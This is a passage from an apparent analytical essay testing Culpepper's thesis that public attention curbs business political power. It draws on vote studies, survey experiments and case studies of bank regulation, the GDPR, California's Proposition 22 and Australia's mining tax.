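Only 63 of the 666 votes fell on days of peak distraction, and on days of moderate distraction money had no more effect than usual. Balles and colleagues also had to estimate constituents' wishes from local political donors, who are richer than most voters. They generally assumed that these donors shared the interests of their employer's industry or the cause they supported. The estimates still agreed well with Californian referendum results and national surveys.

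The timing of the votes was also partly deliberate. When the two parties shared control of government, House leaders were more likely just after a disaster to push through bills that donors wanted and voters opposed. Distraction had about the same effect on votes that this scheduling probably did not affect, which suggests that many representatives also took advantage of the distraction when deciding how to vote.

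The study is a limited test of Culpepper's thesis, mainly because a disaster distracts reporters for a few days without changing how much voters care about medical devices or income tax. It shows what happens when coverage drops briefly on issues of every kind, whereas Culpepper compared issues that voters had followed or ignored for years. The groups in the study included unions and campaign organisations as well as companies. The study still supports the mechanism in his thesis, because representatives behaved as if they expected voters to punish only what the news reported.

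The results conflict with Culpepper's account of donations, which he did not regard as a true source of managers' advantage. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Balles and colleagues treat donations mainly as a sign of a long relationship between a group and a politician and don't try to show that the money itself changed votes. A group that donates regularly may also be the one whose lobbyists explain the bill to the politician.

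## Experiments on news coverage, voters and legislators

Culpepper's thesis depends on news coverage changing what voters want or how much they care, and on legislators responding when they learn of that change. Experiments can test each link without the selection problem that affects the statistical studies, because researchers randomly choose who reads a story or which legislators hear from voters. Apart from chance, any later difference between the groups is then due to the story or the message.

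### Reading about a bank scandal

In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee (2024) tested the first link in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. They surveyed 27,673 people early in 2020, and 17,474 of them took part in a first experiment between February and May. Each participant read a mock news article based on real reporting. Most of the articles described a scandal at a large bank, such as Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of its American customers. A control group read business news about an ordinary company, such as the retailer Office Depot.

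The scandal story came in five versions. One gave only the facts, two added comments from either a left-wing or a right-wing party, one blamed the cosy relations between banks and their regulators, and one followed a single victim. Participants then responded to six statements, including one that bank executives should face jail if they take excessive risks that endanger jobs and the economy. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores meant more support for stricter regulation.

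All five versions raised support for regulation, by between 0.10 and 0.13 points. The average rise of 0.11 is equivalent to one reader in nine moving up a full point and nobody else changing. The differences between the versions could easily be chance, so there is no sign that naming a party or a victim made the story more persuasive. The effect was clear in Australia, France, Germany and the United States but not in Switzerland or Britain, although the results for those two countries were too imprecise to show that they differed from the rest.

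Later that year the researchers ran a second experiment with different banks and scandals. They used the version about cosy relations with regulators, which had worked most consistently, and the average effect fell to 0.06. Effects normally shrink somewhat when researchers reuse their most successful version, because part of its success was probably luck. This time the effect was clear in Australia, France and Britain, but not in Germany, the United States or Switzerland. Culpepper and colleagues think the Swiss reacted less because they trust banks more. On a nine-point scale of trust in big banks, the most common Swiss answer was the midpoint, while in the other five countries it was the lowest score.

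A real scandal can fill the news for weeks, so it could have a much larger effect than one article. The effect could also fade quickly. Participants answered just after reading, so it is unclear whether they would have said the same by the next election. Opinions on banking are also easy to move. In every country, at least 40% of participants said they understood the important issues in finance only slightly well or not at all.

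The main text of *Banklash* reports results on demand for regulation but not on anger. CORDIS's *Banks, Popular Backlash, and the Post-Crisis Politics of Financial Regulation*, a report on the project for its European Union funder, adds that anger helped produce the effect. A later experiment on Facebook measured anger more fully.

### Facebook, importance and anger

Voters may already favour strict rules that they rarely think about, so the thesis depends at least as much on how strongly they care as on what they prefer. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, measured both among 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants answered a first survey in March 2023 and were invited to a second one ten days later. In the second, a randomly chosen group read about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that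 had obtained private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The others read neutral news about a retailer.

The scandal article raised support for regulating technology companies in all four countries, by 0.32 points on a five-point scale in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. People on the left and the right reacted similarly. Readers also rated this regulation as more personally important, by an average of 0.44 points. They said they were more likely to protest, sign a petition or contact a representative about technology companies, but this effect was clear only in Germany and the United States.

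The rise in importance is the closest these experiments come to showing that news coverage increases salience. But the researchers asked about technology regulation on its own, so the answers don't show whether it became more important relative to inflation or immigration. People can also say they might join a protest without committing to it.

Culpepper and colleagues also report that, after people read the scandal article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36% to 50% among centrists and conservatives and from 53% to 63% among progressives. These figures compare the same people before and after reading, without subtracting any change in the control group, so they are weaker evidence than the experimental comparison.

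Anger rose by 1.58 points, far more than any other measure in the study. In the researchers' analysis, anger accounts for more than 99% of the article's effect on support for regulation, perceived importance and willingness to act. The researchers randomly assigned the article but not the anger, so this figure does not prove that anger caused the other changes. A reader who learns that Facebook let private data leak may become angry and also conclude that the rules are too weak, without the anger causing the conclusion. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may have angered readers separately. Support for regulation rose even among people who had felt little anger at technology firms beforehand, by 0.32 points, compared with 0.13 among those who had felt a lot.

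The Facebook experiment is the most relevant of these to AI firms. AI rules, like data rules, are a hard issue on which many voters have no settled view, so news coverage could plausibly change opinion on them too. But the Facebook story had a culprit and millions of affected users, while a warning about what a future AI system might do has neither and may make people more worried than angry.

### When readers hear another side

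Companies usually respond to scandals. The first *Banklash* experiment included an article that praised a bank's chief executive and ended with a point in favour of the banks' position on regulation or taxes. The article had no significant effect on support for regulation. However, its readers had not read the scandal story, so the result doesn't show how well a company could repair the damage from a scandal.

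The survey questions included some of the arguments companies use against regulation. One statement in *Banklash* was that heavy regulation would make credit less available. Respondents in the Facebook survey said whether governments should regulate technology companies more even if this meant fewer innovations like the iPhone. The measured support therefore takes some account of the costs of regulation, but one line in a questionnaire is much weaker than a campaign about lost jobs. Culpepper notes that Swiss business associations helped turn voters against an inheritance tax by arguing that it would kill small and medium-sized firms.

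Research on politicians suggests that a scandal can matter less to voters who know more about the candidate. Culpepper and colleagues cite work by Funck and McCabe in which a scandal made people 12 to 26 percentage points less likely to vote for a candidate when they knew only the candidate's party. When they knew much more about the candidate, the effect often fell to zero. A well-known company with popular products might be similarly protected, though voting for a candidate is a different decision from supporting a rule.

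Outside an experiment, people also choose their own news. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to the Democrats. In a survey of Americans taken within weeks of the collapse, Democrats who had heard about the scandal supported cryptocurrency regulation more than Democrats who had not, by about 0.19 points on a five-point scale. Republicans who had heard about it supported regulation less than those who had not, by 0.21 points. Left-leaning outlets had stressed the lack of regulation, while right-leaning outlets had focused more on Bankman-Fried's morals.

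An experiment a few months later gave a different result. Some of its 968 American participants read an article that covered both themes and carried no news organisation's logo. Support for regulation rose by 0.23 points among Republicans and did not change among Democrats, who were already more favourable. The article could evidently persuade Republicans, but many of them would not have seen such a story in their usual news. An experiment that gives everyone the same text may therefore overstate the effect of coverage in a country with divided media, at least when the scandal involves a partisan figure.

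### What legislators do with voters' views

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested the second link in New Mexico in 2008. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session of the state legislature. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

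Legislators talk to one another, so some in the other half might have learned the results second-hand. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the votes to look for this. He first reported that the information had spread, but after correcting a coding error in 2016, he found too little evidence to conclude that it had changed anyone's vote indirectly. The correction does not change Butler and Nickerson's main finding.

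Other legislators showed little interest in such information. Joshua Kalla ran a field experiment for his doctoral dissertation at Berkeley and concluded that most state legislators do not care about learning public opinion and so misjudge what their constituents believe. Both findings can be true if legislators use clear local figures when given them but seldom look for them. Then a popular view may have no effect on a quiet issue until reporters or campaigners bring it to the legislature.

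Constituents can also contact their legislators directly. For *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2014) worked with a coalition that wanted Michigan's public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned legislators to receive either no calls or about 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents over two weeks. In 2011 a consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the anti-bullying bill and asked whether they would urge their legislator to support it. The firm connected those who agreed straight to the legislator's office.

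Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Extra calls made no further difference. In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015), Bergan suggests that a handful of calls may be enough because state legislators seldom hear from constituents on most issues. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-publicised issues that divide the parties.

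This complicates the idea that business loses power as more voters pay attention. No legislator was due to get more than about 65 calls, and Bergan describes bullying as a fairly low-salience issue without extensive media coverage. Legislators may have treated the callers as a sign of what others thought, or of what others might notice later. A small organised group of citizens can therefore influence legislators on a quiet issue without drawing wide attention to it. A company can also hire a firm to find sympathetic constituents and connect their calls.

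Bergan had earlier tested emails in New Hampshire, where the American Cancer Society was campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. He says in Bridge Michigan's *Want tougher gun laws* that the emails had a strong effect on critical votes. The smoking bill regulated workplaces, so it had more to do with business than the bullying bill. But emails have become very easy to send in bulk, and legislators may now see large numbers of them as weaker evidence that voters care.

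Legislators can also influence voters. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler worked with American state legislators who sent constituents official letters with randomly varied content. Some letters stated the legislator's position on an issue, and voters often adopted it. If a legislator openly sides with a company, some voters may adopt the company's view instead of punishing the legislator.

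### Who gets the meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) examined a different advantage, the ability to get a hearing. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings to seek support for a bill to ban a chemical. All 191 were from one party and had not yet sponsored the bill. In each district, the group had found around a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend.

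The emails requesting the meetings were the same except for a few words. Schedulers in 64 randomly chosen offices read that the visitors were local campaign donors, while schedulers in the other 127 read only that the visitors were local constituents. Neither version said that anyone had given money to that office's representative.

| Most senior person who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
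|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting at all, and that difference could be chance. They were much more likely to meet someone in the top two ranks, which happened for eight of the 64 requests made for donors and three of the 127 made for constituents. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but its exact size is uncertain because there were so few of these meetings.

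Offices may also have read the word "donors" as a sign that the group took the bill more seriously. Kalla and Broockman point out that the lesson for political equality would be much the same, because a group without donors can't send that signal.

This experiment shows that a history of donating can get people meetings with senior officials, although Culpepper did not regard donations as a true source of managers' advantage. The experiment does not show that the meetings changed policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and the House never voted on it. The donors also wanted to ban a product, so this was not a case of business gaining access. Company lobbyists often have years of contact with an office and may have donated directly to its member, so they could have a larger advantage than strangers who send one email.

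The experiment also did not vary public attention, because every office received a request about the same bill at about the same time. To test Culpepper's thesis, researchers would need to send such requests on both obscure and prominent bills, with companies lobbying on the other side, and see whether donors lose their advantage when voters are paying attention.

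## Bank and data rules after the shocks of 2008 and 2013

A sudden shock lets researchers follow one set of rules as public attention rises and falls. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how the agency obtained data from internet companies. Both events drew attention to technical rules that companies already cared about.

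Comparing the same rules before and after a shock keeps the subject constant, which comparing takeovers with executive pay does not. It still doesn't isolate the effect of public attention, because a crash or a leak also changes what regulators and legislators know.

If Culpepper is right, public anger should produce a statute, reporters should move on, and officials should then settle the details with the affected companies. The legal scholar John Coffee called the rise and fall in the strictness of financial regulation a "regulatory sine curve". Rules that stayed strict for years after news coverage faded would count against this pattern.

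### Banks before and during the crash

Banks got favorable treatment in obscure rules before 2008. In 2000, Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset) from regulation, in a law attached to a large spending bill. In 2004, the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, let the largest banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses, so these banks were helping to set their own safety margins.

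The rescues of autumn 2008 drew much more public attention. On 29 September, after many angry calls from constituents, the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue plan. It passed a revised version four days later. Public anger delayed the money but did not stop it, because legislators feared the economy would collapse.

Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the American and British rescues in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014). The US Treasury pressed nine large banks to accept government capital. Some did not want it, but they gave in because their future income depended on the American market and they could not defy its regulators. The British government also wanted the whole industry to take part, but HSBC could refuse because it earned most of its revenue abroad. The government ended up with large stakes in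 the weakest banks. In 2025 it sold its last shares in one of them, the Royal Bank of Scotland, at a total loss of about £10 billion.

Voters in both countries were paying close attention, so attention can't explain the difference. Woll (2016) argues that lobbying can't explain the differences between countries' rescues either. In Woll's account, banks were most powerful when they collectively failed to act, because governments then had to bear the cost of stabilising the economy. This structural power doesn't depend on low public attention.

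Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions, were easier to regulate. In 2007 Germany had asked other large economies to support more transparency from them, but Britain and the United States resisted. After the crash the European Union adopted a directive that required fund managers to obtain authorisation and report to regulators. *Lobbying under Pressure* (Woll, 2013) examines how public attention affected the industry's lobbying. Hedge funds had not been the main cause of the crisis, so public anger at finance in general partly explains the change. But national interests also mattered, since France and Germany had wanted such rules for years and most of the managers worked in London. The industry still softened the text. The Commission had wanted the power to cap funds' borrowing, but the final directive left such limits to the managers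 and national regulators.

### How the Volcker Rule became law

The Volcker Rule bars American banks from proprietary trading, or buying and selling securities for their own profit, and restricts their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, first suggested the idea in January 2009. President Obama's advisers resisted it, and the Treasury's 89-page reform plan that June contained one sentence on proprietary trading.

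Obama endorsed the rule on 21 January 2010, two days after his party unexpectedly lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts. Krawiec and Liu's *The Volcker Rule* describes the change as a political concession to critics who thought the reform too soft on Wall Street. The rule became part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law, which Obama signed in July.

This part of the history fits Culpepper's thesis well. The case against the rule was much the same in 2010 as in 2009, but the government had more reason to fear voters. Even so, banks won concessions before the vote. The final bill let them invest up to 3% of their core capital in the restricted funds and exempted several kinds of trading.

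The most disputed exemption covered market making, in which a bank stands ready to buy and sell securities for its clients. If a pension fund wants to sell €50 million of bonds, the bank might buy them, hold them for two months while it looks for another buyer, and make a profit because the price has risen. The trade looks the same whether the bank was serving a client or betting on the price. A broad exemption would let banks disguise their bets, but a narrow one might make them unwilling to buy the bonds. Congress left five agencies to define which trades qualified.

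### Who met the regulators

The agencies published logs of their meetings on Dodd-Frank, which American agencies do not normally have to do before they propose a rule. Krawiec and Liu counted the meetings at which the Volcker Rule came up. Grouping their categories gives these totals:

| Who met the agencies | July 2010 to October 2011, before the proposed rule | October 2011 to December 2013, before the final rule |
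|---|---|---|
| Financial firms, trade groups, law firms and lobbyists | 405 (90%) | 752 (79%) |
| Other companies | 12 (3%) | 22 (2%) |
| Public interest groups, including unions | 19 (4%) | 108 (11%) |
| Academics, legislators, governments and others | 12 (3%) | 65 (7%) |
| Total | 448 | 947 |

Krawiec found in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* that JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 meetings in the first period, while public interest groups, the rule's Senate sponsors and Volcker himself had 31 combined. The meetings also differed in quality. The head of Goldman Sachs met the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with only two of the chair's senior staff present, while four unions shared one meeting with officials.

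An early request for comments drew about 8,000, of which 91% were versions of one form letter organised by campaign groups. Individuals wrote 515 original letters, which averaged 86 words and mostly expressed anger at banks; one consisted of the word "regulate". The securities industry's trade association sent the longest submission, a detailed legal argument of 19,500 words.

After the agencies proposed a rule, they received 18,450 more letters. All but 381 were form letters. About 60% of the 381 came from companies, trade groups, law firms and lobbyists, and 15 came from public interest groups. Gormley would call this operating room politics, because many letter writers were evidently angry enough to demand a strict rule, but few could tell an official where market making ends and proprietary trading begins.

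Krawiec also found little of the division within business that might have given regulators rival expertise. Hedge funds, which compete with banks' trading desks and might have welcomed the ban, asked for a narrow reading of it because they worried about losing banks' investments. Large institutional investors, whom the rule was meant to protect from conflicts of interest, were almost absent.

Banks also enlisted other companies. Demos' *Wall Street's Backlash Against Reform* cites a Bloomberg report that some banks recommended consultants and law firms to help their clients write letters against the proposal. Krawiec and Liu found that 80% of letters from non-financial companies raised the market-making exemption, a larger share than among any other group of letter writers.

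These counts measure access, not influence. They also don't show a simple decline in attention. Companies and their representatives averaged about 28 meetings a month before the proposal and 30 after it, while public interest groups went from just over one a month to about four.

Some outsiders also had technical skill. The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule* describes how a working group of the Occupy Wall Street protest movement, which included lawyers and former financial professionals, sent the SEC a detailed account of loopholes. In *Examining the Impact of the Volcker Rule on Markets, Businesses, Investors*, Kelleher (2012) told Congress that the watchdog Better Markets had filed more than 110 comment letters on the reform law and held dozens of meetings with regulators.

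A new scandal also drew public attention back to the banks. In May 2012 JPMorgan disclosed heavy losses on the "London whale" trades in credit derivatives, which it had defended as a hedge against other losses. The final rule of December 2013 required banks to tie their hedges to specific, identifiable risks.

### What happened to the rule

Supporters of reform disagreed about how much they had won. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule* concluded that the final rule would improve banking if regulators enforced it properly. AFR Education Fund (2018), which belongs to the coalition behind the form letters, called the rule "already compromised" and blamed reluctant regulators and massive lobbying. Meeting counts can't settle this, because an industry with four-fifths of the meetings might have got most of what it wanted, or might have needed so many because it was losing.

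Delay helped the banks. The central bank gave them until July 2017, seven years after the law passed, to dispose of some older fund investments. Volcker remarked that bankers known for cleverly restructuring other companies apparently couldn't reorganise their own in five years. Delay is a common way to soften a law, and the EU later used it for parts of its AI Act.

In May 2018 Congress exempted most small banks from the Volcker rule. Regulators loosened its trading rules in 2019 and its limits on fund investments in 2020. Under the 2013 version, regulators presumed that a position held for less than 60 days was proprietary trading unless the bank showed otherwise. In 2019 they dropped that presumption and added a new one that positions held for longer were not proprietary trading.

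The same 2018 law raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest federal oversight from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. In 2015, the head of Silicon Valley Bank had asked the Senate for a higher threshold. The bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023.

These changes fit the idea that business recovers as memories fade, but elections explain them too. Nearly all Republicans had voted against Dodd-Frank, and by 2018 they controlled Congress and the White House. If Democrats had won in 2016, the rules might have been loosened much less, even with the same fall in public attention. The loosening also left the central ban in place. Better Markets, a critic of the big banks, judged in its history of the rule that Wall Street had been "largely made to comply" despite years of lobbying against it.

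### German banks win by making noise

After the 2008 crash, the Basel Committee agreed on stricter standards, known as Basel III. They raised the capital a bank needs from 8% to 10.5% of its risk-weighted assets, including a new buffer. Safer loans count for less in this measure. When the EU put the standards into law, German banks wanted to avoid the increase for loans to small and medium-sized businesses.

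The banks' lobbyists first presented evidence to officials in private, which usually works on quiet issues. According to *Forging a new Mittelstand compromise* (Keller 2015), this failed, and the lobbyists succeeded only after they went public. Drawing on Keller's work, Morgan and Ibsen explain that the banks persuaded other businesses and unions that tighter capital rules would reduce credit for small firms. This turned a dispute about bank balance sheets into one about local employers, and politicians could win votes by siding with the banks.

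The EU law of 2013 multiplied the capital requirement for eligible small-business loans by 0.7619, which is 8 divided by 10.5. Take a loan of €1 million with a risk weight of 75%:

- without the discount, the bank needs €1 million × 0.75 × 10.5% = €78,750 of capital
- with it, the bank needs €78,750 × 0.7619 = €60,000

That is exactly what 8% would have required, so for these loans the discount cancelled the whole increase.

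Keller (2018), in *Noisy business politics*, concludes that business can gain by drawing public attention to an issue if it can present its aim as one that people widely accept as legitimate, and so offset its opponents' efforts to mobilise. This contradicts a simple reading of Culpepper, in which more attention always means less business power. It fits the earlier model, in which attention hurts a firm only while the public disagrees with it. The banks' victory was narrow, since most of the new capital rules went ahead.

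Schlake, in *Die Basel III Implementierung in der EU*, traces the German demands to German companies' reliance on bank loans. That explains why German banks and firms wanted the discount. It could also explain part of their success, because any German government would worry about credit for small firms, even without a campaign. Keller's strongest evidence against this is that private lobbying failed and public lobbying then worked, although the same interests existed throughout.

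The discount has lasted and grown. The EU extended it to larger loans and brought the extension forward during the pandemic, as the German savings banks' association notes with approval (DSGV, 2021). The alliance between banks and their customers has lasted too. Deutsches Aktieninstitut, which represents listed companies, has urged the EU to keep lighter capital rules for derivatives that companies use as hedges. It estimates that ending the lighter rules would cost 17 of its non-financial members €32 million to €48 million a year.

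### Snowden and European data law

The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012. The proposal required companies to get explicit consent before collecting personal data and set fines of up to 2% of their worldwide income. American technology firms, trade associations and US officials lobbied hard against it. By May 2013 the European Parliament committee in charge had received more than 3,000 proposed amendments and had postponed its vote. Jan Albrecht, the Green member responsible for the text, complained that the committee was only watering down existing law.

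Snowden's disclosures appeared in early June. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, found that the number of articles on internet privacy tripled in leading newspapers from France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain. That autumn the committee approved a stricter text by 48 votes to 1. Albrecht said its members took only two hours to agree to changes he had not expected them to accept. In March 2014, 621 members of the full Parliament voted in favour.

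The timing makes this one of the best natural tests of Culpepper's thesis, because Snowden exposed government surveillance and nothing in his documents showed that the proposed consent rules would work better than legislators had thought. The salience measure is also separate from the result. The test is weaker on what would have happened without Snowden's disclosures. The committee had not yet voted when the story broke, and much of the evidence that companies were winning comes from Albrecht and other supporters of the law, who had reason to raise the alarm. Rossi's better evidence is that other parliamentary committees had already given opinions that reflected companies' preferences.

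The disclosures also allowed members to vote for privacy as a defence against American spying. Conservatives who had been unenthusiastic about the law now called for a clause against NSA surveillance. The Commission had considered such a clause in 2011 but removed it before publishing its proposal. Parliament put it back, and the final law contains a weaker version.

Kalyanpur and Newman (2019, *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*) think it mattered that the leading opponents were foreign. Money, expertise and contacts help a multinational when an issue gets little public attention, but once people are watching, privacy campaigners can point to the same resources as evidence that foreigners are writing the law. Their summary for a wider audience, *The GDPR transforms privacy rights for everyone*, adds that even European companies suffered by association with their American allies. *Transnational Policy-Making,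 Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation* (Newman, 2016) reports that leaked business position papers and five main parts of the law support this. A shock that embarrassed only domestic firms might therefore have had less effect.

Businesses were also divided over the GDPR. Atikcan studied the lobbying and found that finance and retail firms had the strongest reasons to oppose the regulation, but that a large and varied group of other firms outlobbied them. Some of what looks like a defeat for business may have been a victory for some companies over others.

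Snowden's leaks also had less effect outside Parliament. National ministers, who had to agree to the law too, remained more sympathetic to business, and the final text of 2016 was in many ways closer to their version than to Parliament's. But the maximum fine, 4% of worldwide turnover, was closer to the 5% Parliament had asked for than to the ministers' 2%. Rossi's newspaper counts stop in March 2014, so they don't show how much public attention remained while Parliament and ministers negotiated.

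A companion law to the GDPR never passed. In January 2017 the Commission proposed new rules on the privacy of electronic communications, covering matters such as online tracking. Ministers argued over them for years, and in 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. In November 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR began to apply, the Commission also proposed narrowing that law's definition of personal data.

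### Quiet deals in loud countries

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, which makes Ireland's data regulator the main enforcer of the GDPR against them. Privacy campaigners long complained that it was too slow. In 2023 it fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion, after the board of European regulators overruled it and ordered a fine.

Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan studied how such companies fared in Ireland and how German manufacturers fared in Hungary. The informal bargains between governments and multinationals survived the severe financial crisis that both countries went through after 2008. In Culpepper's summary of their argument, the dependence was mutual, because the companies needed Irish tax policy and a friendly government to defend them in Brussels.

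Irish voters paid close attention to spending cuts and bank rescues, but they didn't direct their anger at foreign manufacturers and technology firms. According to Morgan and Ibsen, one reason was that Irish owners still controlled local banks, shops and utilities and also profited from the foreign investment. Ireland kept its 12.5% company tax rate through an international bailout. In 2016 the European Commission ordered it to collect about €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, and the government went to court to overturn the order. The dispute was on front pages across Europe, so it is awkward to call the arrangement quiet at that point. Ireland's dependence on American investment explains the government's choice better than public inattention does.

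Many Hungarians had borrowed in foreign currencies, and their debts rose sharply when the Hungarian currency fell. Viktor Orbán, a nationalist who came to power in 2010, imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks, but his government kept cooperating with German carmakers on investment and training. Bohle and Regan describe a distinction between "good" foreign investment in manufacturing and "bad" investment in finance. The German bank Bayerische Landesbank and the carmaker BMW were both large foreign companies, but only BMW belonged to the industry that Hungary's growth depended on.

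The experience of the two countries suggests that loud politics threatens business only when the public pays attention to the specific rule at issue. It also suggests that a government can steer that attention toward companies it can do without.

### Strict rules that lasted

Several post-crisis rules stayed in force after news coverage faded. Basel III raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 7%, including the new buffer, and large banks still have to meet it. In December 2013 Britain passed a law requiring its largest banks to separate everyday banking from riskier trading. The separation took effect in January 2019, more than a decade after Lehman failed. In 2025 the government exempted more banks by raising the size threshold from £25 billion of core deposits to £35 billion, but kept the requirement for the largest.

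Culpepper cites work by Scott James showing that the British banks stopped opposing structural reform together once the government was clearly going to impose it. Each large bank then began to fight over what the reform would do to its own business. The Bank of England also had its own specialists and some protection from political pressure, so it relied less on the banks to tell it how much capital was enough. This fits the research on bureaucracies mentioned earlier.

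Repealing a whole law is also harder than loosening its details. A vote to abolish the Volcker Rule or the GDPR would make news and give opponents something simple to campaign against. Changing a 60-day presumption or a definition of personal data gets attention from far fewer people, most of whom work for the companies affected. The banks' larger gains after 2013 came mostly from changes to details like these, which is a reason to judge a reform by its definitions, exemptions and deadlines as well as by whether the statute is still in force.

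## High-salience contests that business won with money and ballot campaigns

Business sometimes wins even when the public is paying attention. German banks won their dispute over capital rules under these conditions, and other companies have won much larger contests, including some they started themselves. If public attention always weakened business, these companies should have lost, and they would have had no reason to take their case to voters.

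### Proposition 22 in California

In September 2019 California passed Assembly Bill 5, which made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors. Contractors have no right to overtime pay, sick leave or unemployment insurance. The ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft kept treating their drivers as contractors, and in August 2020 a San Francisco judge ordered them to stop. They threatened to shut down in the state, and an appeals court temporarily let them continue using contractors.

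By then they planned to escape the law altogether through Proposition 22, a measure on the November 2020 ballot that would keep app-based drivers as contractors. The California Secretary of State's *Proposition 022* (2020) shows that Uber, Lyft and the delivery company DoorDash had each given the campaign $30 million by the end of October 2019. The largest single union contributions against the measure were $1 million. Schattschneider expected the losing side in a conflict to call in the bystanders, as business did here.

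The Los Angeles Times' *How Uber and Lyft persuaded California to vote their way* (2020) cites a Berkeley poll from six weeks before the vote in which 39% of likely voters supported Proposition 22 and 25% were undecided, which leaves about 36% against. Support reached 46% in the same institute's late October poll, and 58.6% of voters approved the measure on 3 November. The companies' campaign had about $204 million, more than 12 times as much as the unions'. Ballotpedia's *California voters approve Prop 22, define rideshare drivers as independent contractors* (2020) ranked the Proposition 22 campaign as the most expensive for a ballot measure in the state's history.

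Many of the advertisements featured drivers who wanted to choose their own hours. The companies also sent messages to drivers and customers through their apps, and warned that they would raise prices, cut jobs or leave California if they lost. They publicised an endorsement from the state branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The campaign had paid $85,000 to a public affairs firm run by the branch's president.

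Some supporters may have misunderstood what they were voting for. In a preliminary survey of people who voted by mail, 40% of those who voted yes said they were ensuring that drivers earned a livable wage. The measure did guarantee drivers 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for time spent on a trip or on the way to a pickup. In 2019, Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley calculated that the guarantee was worth $5.64 an hour after accounting for waiting time and expenses.

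Mark DiCamillo, who ran the Berkeley polls, gave the Los Angeles Times another explanation. Undecided Californians usually vote no because they are wary of change. This time a yes vote kept drivers' working arrangements as they were, and DiCamillo thought this won over most voters who decided late.

The companies have kept most of what they won. A county judge struck down Proposition 22 in 2021, an appeals court restored nearly all of it, and in July 2024 the state's supreme court unanimously upheld drivers' status as contractors. According to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024), the court left a second legal question open. In October 2025 California gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise while remaining contractors. Uber and Lyft accepted this as part of a deal that also reduced the insurance the companies must carry.

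The companies had less success in Massachusetts, where the highest court kept a similar measure off the 2022 ballot because it combined unrelated subjects. In 2024 they settled with the state and agreed to pay drivers at least $32.50 for each hour spent on trips. In November of that year, voters gave drivers the right to unionise.

### The Australian mining tax

On 2 May 2010 Kevin Rudd's Labor government announced a 40% tax on mining profits above a basic return, set at the interest rate on long-term government bonds. If that rate was 6%, a mine with A$1 billion of capital and A$200 million of annual profit would owe tax on A$140 million, ignoring royalties and other deductions. The tax would be A$56 million.

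The Minerals Council of Australia and two of the largest mining companies, BHP Billiton and Rio Tinto, spent about A$22 million on advertising against the tax in less than two months. They said it would eliminate jobs and reduce the value of ordinary people's retirement savings, much of which was in mining shares. Xstrata, another mining company, suspended spending on two projects in Queensland. The government set aside A$38 million for its own advertisements, so money alone doesn't explain why the industry did better.

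On 24 June Labor replaced Rudd with Julia Gillard, who promised to negotiate. Polls suggest that Rudd was in trouble before the miners' advertisements began, though many accounts credit the miners with bringing him down. Labor's support in Newspoll had already fallen from 43% in mid-April to 35% at the start of May. Rudd had just shelved his plan for trading carbon emissions, which he had called a response to the great moral challenge of the time.

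Gillard's ministers settled the details privately with BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata, and announced a new tax eight days after she took office. It covered only coal and iron ore. The basic return rose by seven percentage points, and the effective rate fell to 22.5%. The mine in the example would now be taxed on A$70 million and pay about A$16 million. Smaller mining companies complained that nobody had invited them to the talks. The public campaign had won the largest companies the kind of private bargain that Culpepper expects on quiet issues.

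The new tax began in July 2012. Companies could deduct the market value of existing mines over many years, and the tax raised only A$126 million in its first six months. Ministers had forecast A$2 billion for the year. A conservative government repealed the tax in 2014. In a study of the dispute published that year, the political scientists Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor argued that the industry's structural power worked through ideas, because a threat to stop investing affects policy only as far as ministers and voters believe it.

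### The Swiss inheritance tax

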